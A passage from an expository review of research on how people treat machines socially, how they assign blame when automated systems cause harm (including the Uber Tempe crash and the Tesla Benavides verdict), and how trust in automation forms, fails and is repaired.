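A 2020 robot version of the experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch did not support its hypotheses, even though a robot with a body, a voice and gestures should get more politeness than a screen of text. In the study, 107 students in Munich chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked for their favourite colour and said it planned to paint the bare laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper using Pepper itself, a different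 humanoid robot or a tablet. FORRT's database of replications lists the study as a failed replication in its entry *Are People Polite to Computers?*. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-to-large effect but could have missed a small one.

Age may matter too. According to the preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, but older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. This agrees with Heyselaar's result, since her participants were 23 on average. The preprint's explanation is that familiarity has made younger people less sensitive to a computer's social cues. But people in their forties have used computers for longer than people in their twenties. Perhaps a person's response depends on what computers were like when that person first used one. Older people may also be more polite,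 or less inclined to assume that all devices are connected to each other.

### Shared labels and shared outcomes

Being polite on a questionnaire takes no effort, so it is a poor guide to how people work with a machine. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) used a task closer to work. They asked 56 students to rank 12 objects, including a torch, a pistol and a bottle of salt tablets, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views about every object with a computer and ranked the objects again.

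The computer had no expertise. It produced its ranking by reordering the student's own in a fixed way, so an object the student ranked second, for example, always came fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and everyone read the same text about each object.

Nass and colleagues varied team identity and dependence separately. To vary identity, they told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and told the rest that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". To vary dependence, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

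Dependence affected everything Nass and colleagues measured. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, saw themselves as more similar to the computer and more cooperative, and thought its information was better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team label had no detectable effect on any of these measures. The usual statistic for such comparisons, *F*, is around 1 when a factor makes no difference. For dependence it ranged from 4.92 (friendliness of the information) to 27.90 (cooperation), and for the label it never reached 1.

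The "teammate" label was the part of the experiment that had no effect, but people sometimes remember it the other way round. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020), for example, cites the experiment as a case where people rated a computer more favourably when it was labelled a "teammate" than when it wasn't.

No student in the experiment worked with a human partner, so it can't fully support Nass and colleagues' conclusion that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person. Students whose grade depended on the computer also had a practical reason to listen to it. They may have moved towards its answers hoping that agreement would count in their favour, without feeling any fellowship with it. This motive would explain the rankings better than it explains why the same sentences seemed friendlier. However, Nass and colleagues acknowledge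 that all the questionnaire measures might reflect one generally positive attitude.

O'Neill and colleagues list interdependence and recognition as separate conditions for a human-autonomy team, but in this experiment interdependence seems to have produced recognition. If that holds outside the laboratory, a developer whose own release depends on a coding agent's work may come to regard the agent as a teammate, whatever the company calls it. The developer may also give the agent's advice more weight, which could be risky. In the desert experiment, the students who felt most like teammates moved furthest towards advice that had no basis.

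### Leaving a choice for a robot

Being considerate usually means giving something up. Psychologists measure a small form of this with the social mindfulness task, in which a participant takes one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, before a partner chooses from the remaining two. Taking a blue pen is more considerate because it lets the partner choose between colours.

Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, sent 32 people home for three days with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot that recognizes faces and plays games. Participants spent at least 20 minutes a day with it and did the choice task on the first and third days. They were no more considerate when Cozmo was to choose next than when they were choosing only for themselves. They came to see Cozmo as more humanlike over the three days, but this did not make their choices more considerate.

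One explanation is that robots have no use for objects like pens. Nientimp and colleagues had 180 students rate how useful various objects were to people and to robots, from 0 to 10. The objects from the original task averaged 5.76 for people and 1.30 for robots. They then built a new version of the task from objects with similar ratings for both, such as USB sticks and cable pliers, and 200 other students completed it while imagining a human or robot partner. This time the students did make considerate choices, with no significant difference between the two partners. Describing the robot as having emotions and intentions made almost no difference, as considerate choices rose by 7% with that description and by 6.8% without it.

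A weakness of the second experiment is that the students never chose without a partner. Nientimp and colleagues instead compared trials with three objects, two of them the same colour, against trials with two objects of each colour. Someone picking at random would take an object from the matching pair two times out of three in the first kind of trial, but would take that colour only half the time in the second. Some of the apparent consideration could therefore be chance. If it is real, it suggests that people think about what a robot could use before leaving it a choice, since a reflex would have appeared with pens too.

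### Expecting cooperation without returning it

In economic games, being nice to the machine costs money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might earn £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns £5 and leaves the other with nothing. Some people defect because they expect the other player to defect and want to protect themselves, while others expect cooperation and want to take advantage of it.

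With machines, the second reason seems to matter more. In economic games run by Karpus and colleagues, people expected a machine to cooperate and then exploited it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes this as a possible split in the norm of reciprocity, in which people expect cooperation from an artificial partner but feel less obliged to return it. This fits poorly with CASA, because the expectation carries over from human partners but the obligation, which makes reciprocity a social rule, does not fully carry over.

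People's beliefs about their partner can matter more than how the partner plays. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), described by Yasseri and colleagues, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants learned that their partner was a bot. Similarly, in an older interview study by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer.

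### Three explanations

Researchers have three main explanations for when people treat machines socially, and these lead to different predictions about conversational agents.

| Explanation | Why people respond socially | Prediction for conversational agents |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reflex | Social cues trigger responses that evolved for dealing with people | Nearly everyone responds, and neither long experience nor an "AI" label makes much difference |
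| Novelty | People are not yet used to social behaviour from this kind of machine | Responses are strong at first and fade, as they may have done with desktop computers |
| Machine scripts | People learn habits for dealing with particular kinds of machine | Responses settle into routines that differ from those for people and from one kind of agent to another |

The reflex explanation fails in its original form. It cannot explain why a generation has stopped being polite to computers, or why people cooperate less once they know their partner is a bot. It also fails with current AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI partners created more closeness than human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. If people were responding by reflex to the conversation itself,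 the label should not matter.

A milder version of the claim might still hold. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) argue that cues differ in strength. A face, gaze, gestures, a humanlike or animal-like shape, or a human-sounding voice can each produce a social response on its own, they think, while size, movement and language cannot be relied on to do so. Their low ranking of language is hard to reconcile with the original politeness experiment, in which impersonal text was almost the only cue, although they also think that a machine's responsiveness can be enough by itself. The ranking also conflicts with the three-factor account of anthropomorphism, which implies that fluent language is an especially strong cue. The disagreement may be partly about which kind of language is meant. Lombard and Xu cite evidence that warm, informal language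 with references to oneself has more effect than cold or formal language, and today's chatbots can produce plenty of the warmer kind.

Heyselaar favours the explanation that people treat machines as social partners because the machines are new to them. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that praised its own work was new to them. She also cites studies in which children learned more from a robot tutor at first but lost the advantage after three weeks. In other studies she cites, people who chatted with a bot over three weeks liked it less each time. If she is right, people will eventually stop treating chatbots as social partners too.

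But novelty doesn't easily explain the results of the robot experiments. Only five of the 107 students in Munich had taken part in a robot experiment before, and none of the people who took Cozmo home had ever interacted with a social robot. The robots were new to nearly all of them, yet neither group showed the predicted courtesy. Relationships with machines also don't always weaken over time. Gambino and colleagues cite a study in which people at first felt no trust in a smartphone agent and no sense of partnership with it, but developed both over two months.

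Experience with chatbots does not seem to remove social expectations. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, gave 327 students short scenarios involving ChatGPT's voice mode. In one, the chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is still open. She finds it either open or locked, then thanks the chatbot for sending her there, using the same words and neutral tone in both versions. The chatbot cannot know that the door was locked, but participants who knew tended to expect it to notice the sarcasm and reply accordingly, a mistake people also make about human listeners. About two-thirds of the participants had extensive experience with chatbots, though only 14% had that much experience with the voice mode. Because they were judging somebody else's conversation, the experiment is better evidence of what people expect from a chatbot than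 of how they treat it.

A third explanation also relies on social scripts, which are remembered routines for familiar kinds of situations, such as ordering a drink at a bar. CASA assumes that people apply their scripts for other people to machines without thinking. Gambino and colleagues argue that people now have enough experience with machines to have developed separate scripts for them, which they also apply without thinking. For example, someone might habitually thank a chatbot and feel no guilt about closing the window in the middle of its answer.

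This account fits the mixed results best. Under it, people can expect cooperation from a machine without feeling that they owe it any, and someone in their forties can have different habits from someone of twenty. But it could fit almost any result, because a researcher can always propose a new script after seeing the data. Gambino and colleagues accept that the first task is to find out which scripts exist. They also make a more easily disproved prediction, that habits learned with machines will spread to how people treat each other. A manager who spends all day giving agents blunt orders might start to talk to staff the same way.

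All three explanations also depend on the effect having been real in the 1990s. With ten people per group, the politeness result may have been partly due to chance. The preprint's finding that some older adults still respond socially is the best reason to think it wasn't, so a replication with a large sample of people over 40 would be particularly useful.

People may also cooperate less with a bot because they have thought about it and concluded that it has no use for the money. Researchers could test this by giving participants a second task at the same time, such as remembering a long number. If Reeves and Nass are right, distracted people should fall back on treating the machine as a person, because they lack the attention to correct themselves. Distraction should make little difference if people have learned scripts for machines, and they should go on exploiting the bot.

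## Who gets the blame when a machine acts

People may feel they owe a machine nothing and still blame it when it hurts somebody. Blame usually rests on beliefs about what someone intended, foresaw and could control, and people form these beliefs about machines from little evidence. A machine also has an operator, a manufacturer and often an owner, and people can blame any of them instead.

### What blame usually depends on

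In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Fritz Heider, who had earlier co-created the film about the triangles and the disc, described the grounds on which people hold each other responsible. If a parked van rolls downhill and injures someone, people applying the loosest standard blame the owner simply because it is their van. Under a slightly stricter standard, they blame whoever parked it, even if the brake failed without warning. Under a stricter one, they blame the driver only if the driver could have foreseen the accident, for example after forgetting the handbrake. Under the strictest, they blame the driver only for letting the van go on purpose, and even then they may excuse a driver whose circumstances left no real choice.

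Blame depends on control as well as foresight. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people sometimes blamed an agent less for an outcome if they thought it could not do the action reliably.

When a self-driving car hits someone, different parties may meet different conditions for blame. The car's software may have caused the crash, its engineers may have been the only ones who could foresee the fault, and the person in the driving seat may have had the last chance to brake. It is also unclear what it means to blame a car, since nobody can punish one. Awad and colleagues got similar ratings whether they asked about the car, its manufacturer or its programmer, so people who blame "the car" may mean the company.

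### Intention and outcome

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 people in the United States short scenarios, each with two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. They randomly assigned participants to a version, with 150 to 200 people in each condition, and asked them how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

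In scenarios where a car crashed because a tree fell or somebody jumped in front of it, participants attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver, and judged the car's action worse. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see such a crash as bad luck for a human driver but as an error by a machine. In scenarios about unfair hiring and admissions, participants instead judged a biased person more harshly than a biased machine, and gave a person more credit for correcting a bias.

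Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They base this partly on a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses, with every rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

wrongness = constant + *b*₁ × harm + *b*₂ × intention + *b*₃ × harm × intention

The last term lets intention matter more when the harm is greater. For human actions the three coefficients were 0.182, −0.163 and 0.513, and for machine actions they were 0.345, −0.168 and 0.303. They imply the following changes in wrongness:

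| Change in the action | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| From no harm to the greatest harm, with no intention | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| From no harm to the greatest harm, with full intention | +0.70 | +0.65 |
| From no intention to full intention, with the greatest harm | +0.35 | +0.14 |

Accidental harm counts almost twice as heavily against a machine as against a person, while intention makes more than twice as much difference for a person. When an act is fully intended, however, its outcome matters slightly more for a person than for a machine. For both, intention alone explained at most 2% of the variation in how wrong people judged the acts to be, while harm alone explained over 40%. These results suggest that people judge both mainly by the harm, but adjust for intention much more when the actor is human.

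Hidalgo and colleagues admit that the model needs a "heroic assumption", because changing the actor also changed how harmful and intentional the action seemed. The type of harm may also explain part of the difference, since many low-intention scenarios involved physical injury, while many high-intention ones involved unfairness.

The result of an earlier experiment has also proved fragile. Participants blamed a repairman for diverting a runaway train so that it killed one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction.

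### When the driver and the car both err

Most of those scenarios had a single actor. Awad and colleagues studied cars with two drivers, a main driver and a backup driver that monitored the driving and was ready to correct mistakes. In their first study, each of 786 Americans read about two fatal accidents involving one of four pairings of people and machines. In the first accident, the main driver was rightly staying in lane when the backup driver swerved and killed a pedestrian. In the second, the main driver kept going towards a pedestrian and the backup driver failed to swerve, so both were at fault.

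When only the backup driver erred, it hardly mattered who that was. A machine scored 84 out of 100 for blame and a person scored 87. (These scores combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility, which followed the same pattern.) The results were different when both drivers erred:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
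| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine got less blame when it shared the car with a person than with another machine, even though it behaved the same way. The second study, with 779 people, replaced the two-person and two-machine cars with cars that had only one driver. A fully autonomous car that failed to swerve got a blame score of 76, compared with 60 for a machine with a human backup and 49 for a machine that was the backup to a human.

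Awad and colleagues' figures show that the machine received less blame, while the person received about as much as with a human partner. They nonetheless describe the effect as blame shifting from the machine to the human. Participants rated each driver separately and the scores did not have to add up to 100, so less blame for the machine did not have to mean more for anyone else. Participants also rated people and machines as equally competent, so they did not blame the machine less because they thought it less able. The reason for the effect is still unknown.

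This finding also has limits. In a third study, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and whether a driver was human made no difference. Low scores on this scale are also hard to interpret. Participants gave 33 points to someone who was merely sitting in a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve, which looks like blame by association, the loosest of Heider's grounds for blame.

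Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when a driver had also made a mistake, and that safety regulation might have to make up for it. They thought that reactions to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 supported their findings, because the press focused on an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. But that crash had helped prompt the research, so it isn't an independent test of the findings.

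### Sharing out credit and fault

Participants in these experiments judged strangers. Someone who has worked with a machine has their own reputation to protect, and psychologists have long found that people tend to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else.

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, tested whether people do this with a machine partner. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone app they described as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they gave each student a rank of either 1st or 68th out of 74 players, regardless of performance. The students then rated how much control they had felt over the game and whether the app had acted deliberately.

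Winning or losing did not significantly affect how much control the students felt they had or how deliberately they thought the app had acted, although the effect on their sense of control came close (*p* = 0.06). Less sociable students reported more control after winning than after losing, which fits a self-serving bias. But they also thought the app had acted less deliberately when they lost, whereas people looking for someone to blame should see its actions as more deliberate. The study had few students and used a single question for each rating, so the link with sociability needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study also measured perceived control and intention rather than blame.

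Jia and colleagues think the effect may be weak because losing a treasure hunt has only minor consequences. They cite studies of car accidents in which people did hold an automated car more responsible than themselves. If that finding and Awad and colleagues' are both right, a driver and an onlooker could blame different parties for the same crash, with the driver blaming the car and the onlooker blaming it less because there was a driver.

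### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that the human operator tends to get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares operators to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

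One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Elish argues that in both cases, accounts that stressed human error drew attention away from the design that had made the error likely.

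Her argument explains how this can happen, but a few selected accidents cannot show how often it does. The driving experiments support only part of her argument. They suggest that people blame a machine less when a human is present, but participants did not shift that blame onto the human. The human in those stories could have steered away, so the experiments did not test how people judge someone with little real control.

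Hidalgo and colleagues report that when an organisation delegates work to AI, responsibility tends to move up the chain of command. This may be compatible with Elish's claim, though it at first looks like the opposite, because the manager may be the nearest human left if the machine has replaced the employee who used to do the job.

The two cases below also involve three questions that are easy to confuse: whom people blame, who is legally liable, and who could have prevented the harm. Blame is a matter of opinion. Liability depends on what the law requires, whom prosecutors charge and whom victims sue. The third question is about causes, and it can have several correct answers, because two parties may each have been able to prevent the same accident alone.

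### A test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept reclassifying her and changing its prediction of her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene in an emergency. The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety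 drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

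The criminal case fits Elish's pattern, since only the person closest to the machine faced charges. But Vasquez had control in the ordinary sense, with a brake pedal and a steering wheel that an attentive driver would probably have had time to use. People do her job badly because their attention drifts when a machine rarely needs help. Uber could have foreseen that as easily as she could, and had more ways to deal with it, including a second crew member, a camera that checked where the driver was looking, or working emergency brakes.

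### A verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee accepted responsibility and pleaded no contest to careless driving, the Miami Herald reported. He settled with the victims' side for an undisclosed sum. The lawsuit against Tesla went to a jury trial in July 2025. This was unusual, as such cases against the company often end in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025).

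In August the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not oblige him to pay the rest. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

At the trial, Tesla's lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing. According to Michigan Public (2025), he argued that this left the dropped phone as the only cause. The phone explains why McGee crashed on that trip and not on the others. But drivers often drop things, so it is also reasonable to ask what would stop the car when that happens.

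The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) disputes three measures that the victims' side said Tesla could have taken: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, using a camera to check that the driver was watching, and making the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that extra automatic braking can cause collisions from behind, and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. The last point is the most serious, because a driver with a foot on the accelerator might have crashed without Autopilot too.

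A longer Autopilot lockout would have been a simpler measure, requiring no new sensors. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how the car disabled Autopilot when a driver repeatedly ignored its warnings, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had triggered this lockout 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. An expert for the victims' side thought a longer lockout would have prevented the collision, but Tesla called that claim speculative. McGee might not have driven more carefully without Autopilot, but his inattention was unsurprising after 22 earlier lockouts.

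Awad and colleagues' forecast was only moderately accurate here. The jury put most of the fault on the driver. When a machine had a human backup in Awad and colleagues' first study, the machine received about 44% of the blame assigned to the two, so Tesla's 33% is, if anything, low by comparison. The comparison is rough because the jurors heard detailed evidence and McGee was speeding. But punitive damages made the verdict very expensive for Tesla, even though it was blamed less than the driver.

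Claims Journal (2026) reported in February 2026 that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, had upheld the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company has done nothing to deserve punishment when the driver was primarily responsible. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case tracker, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed.

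### Giving people a role they can perform

Both companies treated a human as the main safeguard, though they had reason to expect that the human would sometimes fail. Designers can check for this beforehand by asking, for each way the machine might fail, what the person would notice, how much time they would have and what they could do. If the person would have half a second and no warning, the company might still be able to blame them, but they would not be much of a safeguard. The designers would then have to change the machine, slow it down or restrict where it operates.

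Past behaviour should count as well. If a driver has ignored warnings 20 times, the manufacturer has evidence of how they may behave on the next trip, and a penalty that takes a few seconds to clear makes little use of that evidence.

Moving all the blame to the machine would also cause problems. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might learn not to correct a car's mistaken swerve if doing nothing meant the car got the blame. They also mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores partly to reduce their responsibility for releasing a defendant. People need to remain answerable for the decisions they can actually make. This is easier to arrange if the system records who was in control and what information they had.

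The same reasoning applies to office work. A developer who has to approve every command from a coding agent is formally in charge, but after several hundred approvals in a day they may click without reading. If the agent then deletes a database, the log will show the developer's approval, whatever job title the company gives the agent. The developer would be much more likely to catch the mistake if the system asked only about commands that are hard to undo and showed what each one would change.

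## How trust in a machine forms, fails and recovers

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and people sometimes rely on a machine without trusting it much.

In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can even rely less on an aid they trust more. In research that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

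### Three bases of trust

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information, each with a counterpart in trust between people.

| Basis | What it concerns | Counterpart between people | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, and how reliably | Ability | Its last 20 changes worked |
| Process | How it works | Integrity | It runs the tests before it submits a change |
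| Purpose | Why its designers built it | Benevolence | Its designers meant it for this kind of code |

People also infer one basis of trust from another, for example by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method. Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. The bases need not develop in a fixed order. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose, before they had much experience of its performance.

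The intentions people attribute to a machine affect their trust through its perceived purpose. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. Someone who sees a machine as wanting things can attribute goodwill or malice to the machine itself instead of its designers, as viewers of Heider and Simmel's film did when they called a cardboard triangle mean.

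Atkinson and Clark (2013), in *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, describe informal interviews about Robonaut, a robotic assistant for astronauts. The astronauts said that their trust depended on safety and predictability, but the developers thought that dressing the robot in a spacesuit had won them over by making it look like one of the team. If the developers were right, the suit increased trust without making the robot any better at its job.

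A machine built to help can still be wrong, so its maker's goodwill is a poor guide to its accuracy. Purpose matters most when the maker's interests differ from the user's. For example, a shopping assistant that earns commission for its maker might very reliably find the product with the highest commission.

### When to rely on a machine

A simple rule shows how much accuracy a person should require. Suppose someone can either do a task or leave it to a machine. They would get it right with probability *p*ₕ, and the machine would with probability *p*ₘ. A correct result is worth *V*, an error costs *C*, and doing the task personally takes effort worth *e*. The expected values are:

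- **Doing the task:** *p*ₕ*V* − (1 − *p*ₕ)*C* − *e*
- **Relying on the machine:** *p*ₘ*V* − (1 − *p*ₘ)*C*

Relying is better when its expected value is higher. Both expressions contain −*C*, which cancels out and leaves:

*p*ₘ(*V* + *C*) > *p*ₕ(*V* + *C*) − *e*

Dividing by *V* + *C* gives the rule:

***p*ₘ > *p*ₕ − *e*/(*V* + *C*)**

For example, if a person is right 85% of the time, *e* = 1 and *V* + *C* = 20, the threshold is 0.85 − 1/20 = 0.80. If *V* and *C* are both 10, a machine with 80% accuracy has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6, the same as the person's 8.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 6. Relying on a machine slightly less accurate than oneself therefore makes sense, because it saves effort.

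The effort saved matters less as the stakes rise. If *V* + *C* is 200, the threshold is 0.845, almost the person's accuracy. If instructing the machine takes more effort than doing the task, *e* is negative and the machine has to be more accurate than the person. The rule leaves out checking the machine's work, which can make a less accurate machine worth using if checking takes little effort.

People can also misjudge their own accuracy. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants were more confident in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. In another study, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way.

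### Over-trust and under-trust

Nobody knows *p*ₘ exactly, so people act on an estimate. In terms of the rule, over-trust is an estimate that is too high for the case at hand, and under-trust is one that is too low. A wrong estimate does harm only if it leads to the wrong choice. With a threshold of 0.80, someone who thinks a 70% accurate machine is 90% accurate will rely on it and lose an average of (0.80 − 0.70) × 20 = 2 per task. Someone who thinks a 95% accurate machine is 75% accurate will do the task themselves and lose an average of 3. Someone who thinks that same machine is 85% accurate loses nothing, because they still rely on it.

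People also trust automation too much or too little outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed either to a person or to AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from AI. Corrections measure reliance rather than trust, so the teachers may have thought AI was more accurate, or they may have had another reason to leave its score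 alone.

To decide when to rely on a machine, people need to know how its accuracy varies between kinds of case, as well as its average. Suppose a machine is right 98% of the time on routine cases, which make up four-fifths of the work, and 58% of the time on unusual ones. Its average is 90%, so someone who knows only the average, and relies on the machine whenever they think it is at least 80% likely to be right, will always rely on it. If they are 85% accurate on both kinds of case, they would do better to handle the unusual ones themselves.

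Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between trust and capability, from two related properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its capability at a particular moment. A developer with specific trust might let an agent write tests but not change a database.

People's self-reported trust in an AI can be almost unrelated to its accuracy. In *Guided By AI* (2024), an experiment on AI suggestions for exploring data, 71% of participants agreed that they trusted the suggestions, but the correlation between trust and the AI's accuracy was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

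### What raises and lowers trust

People's trust in a machine seems to depend most on how well it performs. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of earlier studies and found that trust was most strongly associated with characteristics of the robot, especially its performance. Trust was moderately associated with the environment. There was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered, though this may be partly because few studies had examined them.

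Trust takes time to catch up with performance. Lee and See describe this with a first-order differential equation, whose simplest form is:

d*T*/d*t* = (*P* − *T*)/*τ*

Here *T* is trust, *P* is the machine's performance on the same scale, and *τ* is a time constant. After a sudden change in performance, the gap between *T* and *P* shrinks by about 63% over each period of length *τ*. A person with a large *τ* keeps trusting a machine long after it has deteriorated. A similar time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on automation in one set of experiments.

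Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. The simple equation misses this difference because it treats successes and failures alike. Trust also affects how much people see of a machine's performance. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller and switches it off can no longer watch it work, and so may never learn that an engineer has fixed it.

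This feedback may explain why early errors do lasting damage to trust. Lee and See report that when a system started out unreliable and then improved, people continued to trust and use it less. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. A company that releases an agent too early may therefore lose users who will never try the improved version.

Trust also depends on how predictable a machine's errors are. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error, which operators could learn to correct for. Researchers' estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply include 90%, 70% and 60%. These estimates may differ partly because, under the reliance rule, the accuracy a person needs from a machine depends on the stakes, the effort it saves and how well they could do the task themselves.

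Errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if it failed on an easy task than on a hard one. This is reasonable if the same tasks are hard for the machine and for people, because a machine that fails at easy tasks would then probably fail at hard ones. But a chatbot can get a simple date wrong and still summarise a long contract correctly, so the same reasoning can lead people to stop using it for work it does well.

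### Apologies, denials and explanations

Researchers have tested whether a machine that makes a mistake can win back trust by apologising, denying responsibility, explaining what happened or promising to do better. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counts three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it made things worse.

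Accepting blame usually repairs trust better than denying it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility worked better than denials, and a denial was sometimes worse than no response. However, *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming an outside cause worked best and admitting a lack of integrity worked worst. These results may be compatible, because a believable outside cause, such as a blocked corridor, gives people no reason to doubt the robot's ability, while an unconvincing denial gives them a new reason to doubt its honesty.

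Esterwood and Robert (2023) suggest in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* that the minds people attribute to robots may also explain some of the mixed results. An apology might mean more to someone who believes the robot can feel.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes a University of Michigan study in which no strategy fully restored trust after three mistakes. Lower trust is probably correct if a robot has failed three times and nobody has fixed it, though the researchers worried that people were losing out on robots that could learn from their errors. *WSM-Aware HRI* also cites evidence that a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing after a simpler repair.

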